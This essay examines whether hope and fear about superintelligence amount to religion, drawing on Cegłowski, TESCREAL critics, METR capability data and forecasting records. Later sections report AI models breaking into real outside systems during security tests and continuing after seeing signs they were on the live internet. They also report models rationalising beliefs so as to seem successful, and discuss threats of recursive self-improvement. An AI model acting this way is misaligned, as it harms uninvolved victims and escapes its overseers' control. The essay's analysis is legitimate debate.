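- The brain is ordinary matter, so electronics could in principle imitate it.
- Many kinds of mind are possible, and nothing caps intelligence at the human level.
- Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
- An electronic mind would work at the speed of electronics.
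- Such a mind would want to improve itself, and could do so repeatedly.

None of these steps is religious, and Cegłowski thinks most people will easily accept the first two. He attacks the later ones, arguing that nobody has defined intelligence well enough to know whether it can keep increasing. A surgeon can't improve his skill by finding the part of his brain responsible for it and operating on it, and an artificial mind's abilities might be just as hard to isolate. The smartest person Cegłowski ever met was a roommate who lay around smoking cannabis and playing World of Warcraft, so perhaps a brilliant machine wouldn't want to improve itself either.

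These objections vary in quality, but they all concern minds and machines, so research can bear on them. This is a real but limited difference from the Rapture, because a proposed mechanism may not work, as with designs for perpetual motion machines. The mechanism proposed for the Singularity also accounts only for the machines' intelligence, not for their kindness or anyone's survival through uploading.

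The defenders also say that the Singularity depends on human work and could fail. Wood defended transhumanists against Jones on this point but conceded that one Facebook group's banner called their victory inevitable. One of his counterexamples was Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research to end ageing and stresses that nobody can guarantee its success. This clearly separates such transhumanists from Lindsey, but less clearly from religion in general. Fyodorov thought that God wanted people to raise the dead by their own efforts, and many nineteenth-century Protestants believed that Christians had to improve the world before Christ would return.

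Cegłowski even counts the need for work as a religious feature. He says believers feel that they must act now because the fate of the world is in the balance, and adds, "And of course, they need money!" This is somewhat unfair, because critics can compare singularitarians to prophets if they call the future inevitable and to preachers asking for donations if they say it depends on what people do. We learn little about the belief from a comparison that fits either way. We would also expect urgency and fundraising from people trying to stop an epidemic.

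Another difference is that the Rapture rewards faith. Nothing in the theory of the Singularity requires that only believers reach the digital heaven, though critics sometimes assume that singularitarians expect this. A hostile superintelligence would kill the people who predicted it along with everyone else, and a cure for ageing would work on people who had dismissed the idea. People who stay as they are need not suffer for it either. In *The penalty of Adams*, a review of Becker's book and another by the critic Adam Kirsch, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026) argues that new forms of life needn't wipe out older ones. He points out that simple cells without a nucleus found even more places to live after complex cells evolved. This is true, but it is not much comfort, since a great many other species have died out after humans arrived.

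Cryonics is a partial exception. People who pay to have their bodies frozen after death, in the hope that future doctors will revive them, have to believe beforehand that this is possible, and anyone who didn't sign up misses the chance. The best-known exception is Roko's basilisk, named after a user of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. In 2010 Roko imagined a future superintelligence that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* treats the story as implicit religion, and its title alludes to Blaise Pascal's argument that it is prudent to bet on God. The likeness is close. The basilisk even spares people who have never heard of it, as some theologians thought God would. But the forum deleted Roko's post, so the story is poor evidence of what singularitarians in general believe.

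Money and position are a bigger problem for the defenders than faith is. If uploading or a cure for ageing were expensive, the first people to get it would probably include investors and engineers who had believed in it early. They would get it because of their wealth rather than their belief, but outsiders might find it hard to tell the difference.

### The outside view

Cegłowski's talk also contains the best attempt to turn the joke into an argument. He asks his audience to imagine visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years and that humanity must prepare for the "Great Upbeaming". After an hour's conversation, their case seems unanswerable. Someone who takes the inside view examines the case on its merits, finds no flaw and joins the movement. Someone who takes the outside view notices the robes, the remote compound and the way they speak in unison, considers how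 similar claims have fared, and concludes that the visitors are a cult, however good their arguments sound.

The reason to trust the outside view is that people can be poor judges of arguments. Cegłowski describes listening to a radio show about conspiracies while driving through the woods, and pulling over under a streetlight because he was convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He also cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who as a young man was persuaded by one crackpot history after another. Because the histories contradicted each other, Alexander concluded that his feeling of being persuaded was weak evidence that an argument was right.

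Cegłowski then describes how belief in superintelligence looks from outside. Believers talk about trillions of future lives, imagine themselves as the few heroes who can save them, and expect an all-powerful being that will be either benevolent or "the Devil". He counts four ways in which superintelligence is supposed to offer immortality, one of which is persuading whoever runs our simulated universe to restore us from a backup. He calls this "Religion 2.0". Doctorow recommended the talk on Boing Boing (2016) and agreed that the idea was "fundamentally evidence-free".

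The talk was still circulating ten years later. In it, Cegłowski had called AI risk "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) quotes the line but stops at "experiment", which makes it sound like a permanent truth about the subject rather than a claim about the technology of 2016 that later machines could overturn.

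The talk's opening example also shows what an outside view can miss. Before the first atomic test, someone at Los Alamos asked whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. A scientist who warned of this would have sounded like a doomsday prophet. The physicists settled the question by calculating whether the reaction could sustain itself, not by looking at who was worried, and decided there was a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski says they could trust the result because they understood the relevant physics fairly well. By his own account, nobody understands minds that well. That is a reason to distrust confident predictions of disaster, but it also means nobody can do the calculation that would rule a disaster out.

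Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI-risk writer who founded LessWrong, rejects this kind of reasoning. In *The Importance of Self-Doubt*, the pseudonymous writer multifoliaterose had accused him of delusions of grandeur, saying that nobody could reasonably think himself the most important person in history without having visibly changed humanity's fate. Yudkowsky answered that "Reversed stupidity is not intelligence", meaning that a claim doesn't become false because foolish people make similar claims. He said that you have to think about AI to learn how to build a safe one, and that arguments about his psychology "can't possibly yield information about the real world".

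That goes too far. If a smoke alarm goes off whenever somebody makes toast, its record is some evidence about whether the house is on fire now. A commenter called khafra put the disagreement better. People who think they are among the most important in the world, and have nothing visible to show for it, are usually wrong. Yudkowsky's membership in that group should therefore lower the probability that he is right, perhaps by a lot. But khafra said it is an open question whether that is enough to outweigh the evidence about AI itself.

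As a hypothetical example, suppose a careful person expects 200 of 1,000 dramatic forecasts about technology to come true, so that each has a 20 per cent chance. Suppose 20 per cent of the true forecasts and 60 per cent of the false ones resemble religious belief. Then 40 true forecasts and 480 false ones have the resemblance. Someone who learns only that a forecast sounds religious should lower their estimate of its chance from 20 per cent to 40 in 520, or about 8 per cent.

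Suppose independent evidence turns up for 60 per cent of the true forecasts and 2 per cent of the false ones, whether or not they sound religious. The evidence is then 30 times as likely to turn up for a true forecast as for a false one. Of the forecasts that sound religious, 24 of the 40 true ones have it, and so do about 10 of the 480 false ones. A forecast with both the resemblance and the evidence therefore has about a 71 per cent chance of being true (24 in 34). The odds that a forecast is true start at 1 to 4, fall to 1 to 12 given the resemblance, and rise to 30 to 12 given the evidence as well.

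In this example the resemblance removes more than half of the original probability, so critics are right to count it, though good evidence can easily outweigh it, as defenders say. But the result depends on the new evidence being thirty times likelier if the forecast is true. If it were only three times likelier, it would just cancel the resemblance and return the estimate to 20 per cent. If it were a brilliant book that would have persuaded just as many readers had its thesis been false, the estimate would stay at 8 per cent. Alexander's experience with crackpot histories is a warning about that kind of evidence. Critics can make the opposite mistake by counting the resemblance twice, as they would if they began at 20 per cent because the Singularity sounds like a cult and then lowered the estimate for the same reason.

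Ćirković thinks the argument should move to the evidence, and calls the possibility of superintelligent AI an "ultimately empirical claim". He also accuses Becker of contradicting himself by calling superintelligence an impossible fantasy while demanding heavy regulation to stop companies building it. But Becker can consistently worry about what companies do with their money and power while they pursue a fantasy. Ćirković says that witches would be very dangerous if they existed, but belief in witches killed tens of thousands of people even though there were none. He also attributes much of Becker's case to radical socialist ideology. Transhumanists dislike it when critics use this kind of argument, which judges a belief by its origins, against them.

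### Transhumanists who accept the comparison

Ćirković, a defender of transhumanism, complains in a footnote that Kirsch quotes Paul's promise that "we shall be changed" only as traditional teaching about the end of the world. He thinks Kirsch should have recognised the passage as one of the movement's cultural roots, even though critics use texts like it to embarrass the movement.

The sociologist James Hughes also accepts that the movement's hopes have religious roots. He finds hopes for a better society and a longer-lived body in Isaiah, in Paul and in Buddhist prophecy, and thinks Enlightenment thinkers kept those hopes but proposed to fulfil them through science. He also thinks most singularitarians expect that they and other well-connected technical people will be among the lucky ones, with others left behind. Hughes, who is on the left of the movement, wants everyone to have access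 to the technologies, so for him the religious comparison can expose a political fault without refuting the whole project.

Giulio Prisco, who called transhumanism essentially religious in comments on Jones's essay, later republished those comments with a long extract from the essay. Prisco (2015), in *The Marxist and Christian Roots of Transhumanism*, praised Jones's history but dismissed his conclusion about technological determinism as a "tired old strawman". Prisco thinks people might raise the dead in the far future and that current science doesn't entirely rule it out. He describes this hope as "how I (and others) get through the night".

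This is a frank description of religious consolation, and it makes Prisco harder to embarrass than Singularity Utopia. It also makes his hope hard to test, because almost no discovery made in the meantime could rule out a possibility in the far future. Yet he doesn't treat it as beyond question. When a reader suggested that parts of the cosmist outlook must be "axiomatically true", since computer science would work whatever astronomers discovered about the shape of the universe, Prisco objected that physics is an experimental science.

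## The charge against people who fear AI, and the evidence on it

"Rapture of the nerds" began as a joke about hope. MacLeod's soldier was mocking people who had wanted to become gods, and the Rapture is good news for everyone it takes. Critics also use the joke against people who fear that AI will kill everyone, even though these people don't expect anyone to be saved. The critics have some reason to, because the hope and the fear both rely on the intelligence explosion, after which everything depends on the machines. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) allowed for both immortality and extinction. The Christian story also has a frightening part, since the Tribulation follows the Rapture.

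AI-risk believers, whom critics call "doomers", think advanced AI could plausibly kill or permanently disempower humanity. They gained a prominent spokesman on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, and said both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

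Three days after the resignation, the historian Nils Gilman used it to introduce a podcast conversation with Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*. In *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026), Kelly said there was some truth in "the rapture of the nerds", because people expect AI either to bring heaven on earth or to kill us all, with "nothing in between". Kelly is religious, but he doesn't believe in utopias. He expects slow, uneven improvement that creates new problems as it goes, and he calls this outlook "protopian".

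Gilman took his title from Eric Voegelin, a German-American political philosopher who accused Marxists and fascists of trying to "immanentize the eschaton", which means bringing about the last judgement within ordinary history by human effort. Gilman thinks people in Silicon Valley are doing the same without having read Voegelin, whether the end they promise is abundance or extinction, because in both cases a small group of initiates believes it is overseeing a technical process that will soon bring about that judgement.

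Voegelin's criticism fits some company bosses better than Coxon. Its targets wanted to bring the end about, whereas Coxon resigned in protest at the people he thought were doing so. Competitive pressure, which also drives arms races, can explain why alarmed people keep building AI without any appeal to religion. Gilman reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, blamed this pressure, since a company that stops alone only hands the lead to a rival. Vinge had argued in 1993 that governments would be in the same position even if they were in deadly fear of the technology.

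### One label for two beliefs

Kahn (2026), in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, makes the charge more bluntly. He compares Elon Musk, who predicted that money won't matter in 2036, to a preacher who asks for tithes because the millennium is near. He also finds a god and an afterlife in Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper on whether we live in a computer simulation. Bostrom does compare the people running a simulation to gods, and says they might reward or punish us. But Kahn overstates Bostrom's conclusion, which is that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations die out before they can run such simulations, almost none choose to run them, or we are almost certainly living in one. Kahn's case is also stronger for hopes about AI than for fears of it, since Musk's moneyless future is a happy one.

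Other critics connect the hopeful and the fearful through their shared history. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a "bundle" of seven movements. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, lists them as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, modern cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Rationalists try to correct systematic errors in human thinking, and effective altruists try to use evidence to do the most good they can. Many AI-risk believers came from these two groups, so the acronym groups them with Kurzweil. Maréchal calls the bundle a "cult of AI" that now has political power. Wallens (2026), in *The End of the World As We (Don’t) Know It*, goes further and argues that the industry's warnings of extinction conceal reactionary aims.

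Torres has called TESCREALism "a new, secular religion". Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* argues that an effective altruist can worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism, and that many do. The acronym is useful for tracing who argued with whom, and some of the same people were on the Extropians list in the 1990s, but we can't use it to work out what a particular person believes. The seriousness of Coxon's warning doesn't depend on whether uploading is possible or whether anyone wants to live forever.

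The essayist Rebecca Solnit (2026) makes a different complaint in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*. She says we needn't wonder whether AI might destroy the world, because companies are already burning enormous amounts of gas to power their data centres. Her argument is about which danger deserves attention first, and it could be right even if Coxon is right too.

### Evidence from outside the story

Researchers can now experiment on AI risk, which Cegłowski wrote in 2016 that nobody could do with the technology of the time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that by November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours on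 new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and was doubling about every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025 it had doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026). At that older pace, it would have reached only about seven hours by November 2026.

The horizon is a rough estimate. In January, METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to include the uncertainty in human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to about 62 hours.

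*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes, so a jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early progress look less impressive, but it doesn't explain the recent progress, which has all been on longer tasks.

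A bigger limitation is the kind of work involved. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Whether machines can take over AI research depends on this sort of judgement as well as on coding.

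METR has also looked for Good's feedback loop, or recursive self-improvement (RSI), inside a company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's central estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and its view that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. But outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

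Even if the estimate is right, an intelligence explosion need not follow. Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year *if* the acceleration compounds. We would expect a single doubling of research speed early in an explosion, but also if AI were simply a very good research tool.

The evidence about control comes from accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. The models mostly used basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords. In some cases an older model carried on after seeing evidence that it was on the open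 internet, while the newest model stopped once it realised this. Anthropic found that none of the models had tried to escape or to copy itself elsewhere. It later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

These models were trying to finish an exercise, not plotting against anyone, and they discounted signs that the victims were real. This is weak evidence for the fear that a machine will hate us, which is the fear critics most like to compare to belief in the Devil. It is better evidence for the more mundane fear that a capable system will do harm while pursuing a narrow goal and that the people in charge will find out late, as happened when Anthropic's first search missed one of the four cases.

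METR's figures are some evidence of how capable machines are becoming, and the break-ins are some evidence of how reliably people control them. We can't get a probability of extinction from any of this, because it doesn't show whether a much more capable system would want to harm humanity, whether it could kill people who were fighting back, or whether engineers will fix the problem first. An AI-risk believer has to argue for those steps separately, and a sceptic can accept every measurement and still reject them.

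### The record of the dates

Vinge committed himself to a range of dates and kept to it, whereas prophets often avoid committing themselves or move the date. In 1993 he cited the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising results within thirty years. To avoid doing the same, Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. If he was wrong, he said, computer hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, and nothing would ever "wake up". Lindsey did not describe how his own prediction could fail. Vinge died in 2024, and the period he gave has four years left.

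Other predicted dates have been less accurate. I. J. Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. Kurzweil's predicted date of 2045 is too far away to judge.

Kelly has long suspected that such dates depend more on the forecasters than on the machines. In 2007 he proposed the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people predict a wonderful technology will arrive just before they die. Kurzweil would be 97 in 2045, and Vinge would have been in his mid-eighties in 2030, so both roughly fit. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the idea on 95 predictions of human-level AI and found no such pattern. The research group AI Impacts later reexamined the data and agreed. But Armstrong and Sotala did find that over a third of the forecasters had put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. That range is suspicious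 because it is near enough to be exciting but too far off for the forecasters to be proved wrong soon.

Kelly told Gilman that people can recognise a singularity only afterwards, as with the invention of language, and that every point on an exponential curve looks like the moment before take-off. The Singularity would therefore always be "about to happen". This holds if the doubling time is constant, but not if it keeps shrinking, as the design times do in the fast version of Good's explosion. METR's doubling time has fallen from seven months to under four, which is a reason not to dismiss that second possibility. But it has fallen only once, and METR changed its tasks in the meantime.

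The predicted dates of catastrophe have also moved closer to the present. Coxon wrote that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, sets the "doomer" scenario beside a list of dates on which the world was supposed to end and did not. The list is good evidence that people predict doom too readily, but weaker evidence that doom never comes, because if a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to list it.

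Waiting until 2030 won't settle the matter either. Suppose we trust two forecasters equally, and one gives extinction by then a 10 per cent chance while the other gives it 0.1 per cent. If we survive, our trust in the first should fall only from 50 to about 47 per cent, because the first had given survival a 90 per cent chance and the second 99.9 per cent. The useful tests are predictions about what machines will be able to do before then.

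### What lies between heaven and extinction

Kelly's "nothing in between" is inaccurate if he means that AI-risk believers allow only two outcomes. Gilman reports that Hubinger put the chance of extinction this decade above 10 per cent, and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sees a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes besides extinction. Both estimates allow for other outcomes. Gilman endorses a complaint that Hubinger's estimate was more or less made up, and it is certainly a judgement rather than a calculation. Mowshowitz thinks that fast self-improvement would probably kill everyone, but he also says that the companies could stop, the estimates could be wrong, and the effects could be smaller than expected.

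Vinge considered a still wider range of outcomes, including a world where machines keep humanlike minds as components, one where unaltered people are treated kindly, and one where the Singularity never comes and progress ends in a golden age.

Kelly's complaint still has some merit. If a machine could overpower all human institutions, the result would depend mostly on its goals, and middling outcomes would be harder to imagine. The disagreement is over whether a machine could do that. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think AI will transform society, but that people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology does. They reject the belief that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, which they find among AI executives and, to their surprise, among some of the industry's strongest critics. This belief is close to the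 determinism that Jones found in Kurzweil, but they explain it without going back to the ideas of a medieval abbot.

They give the example of medicine, where AI might find new drugs very quickly but clinical trials would still take years, so anyone who wants the benefits also has to work on making trials faster. They also point out that when AI agents tried to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

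This isn't a compromise between Kurzweil and Coxon. A year earlier, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) had included a section on why it is hard to find a middle ground with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The two sides disagree about how AI gets its power over the world. The argument from bottlenecks also applies better to cures than to disasters, because a drug company has to wait for a regulator's permission, whereas the Claude models that broke into real companies acted without permission.

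### Sects and scorekeepers

Some groups around AI do behave like sects. In *Rationalist Cults of Silicon Valley*, Leslie (2025) admires much about the rationalists but discusses the Zizians, a small offshoot that the authorities have linked to several killings. Creative Good's *The cult* (2026) describes a New Yorker profile of a Vermont group that wants to save the world from AI, and whose founder tells followers to cut off all contact with outsiders. Among those hopeful about AI, the engineer Anthony Levandowski founded a church for an AI god, closed it in 2021 and announced its return in 2023. He said a "couple thousand people" were joining him, according to The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*.

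These cases are real, but journalists choose them because they are strange. They would be stronger evidence if such groups were shown to be more common among AI-risk believers than among yoga teachers or political activists. Insiders' accounts tend to be biased the other way. An AI company employee quoted in TaxProf Blog's *Searching for God in Silicon Valley* (2026) denies that colleagues are filling a "God-shaped hole" and says that the work itself brought them to the old religious questions. That may well be true, but a believer would probably say the same even if it were not.

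A more useful test is whether people publish results that could embarrass them. METR reported the tasks that models failed as well as the ones they passed. ErnestScribbler checked METR's most famous chart, posted the code and asked METR for the data to test one remaining bias. Anthropic publicly changed its mind about the break-ins. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A LessWrong post, *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, objected that models often "rationalize", adopting whatever beliefs let them seem to succeed. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* listed "motivated reasoning" as one of two alignment problems behind the incidents. The post may not have influenced Anthropic, but its criticism of a company full of AI-risk believers turned out to be largely right. Sects don't usually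 welcome such criticism. This openness had limits, though, because some findings had to be redacted for commercial reasons.

Disappointed prophets often change the date because that is easier than changing the belief. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, set herself a stricter test by publishing a range. Early in 2026 she predicted that the longest time horizon of any AI model at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance that it would be under 15 and a 20 per cent chance that it would be over 40. When a new model reached about 12 hours within weeks, she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. By November METR's figure had risen to 27 hours. The forecast she had thought too low was close to that figure, though the comparison is rough because the tasks had changed.
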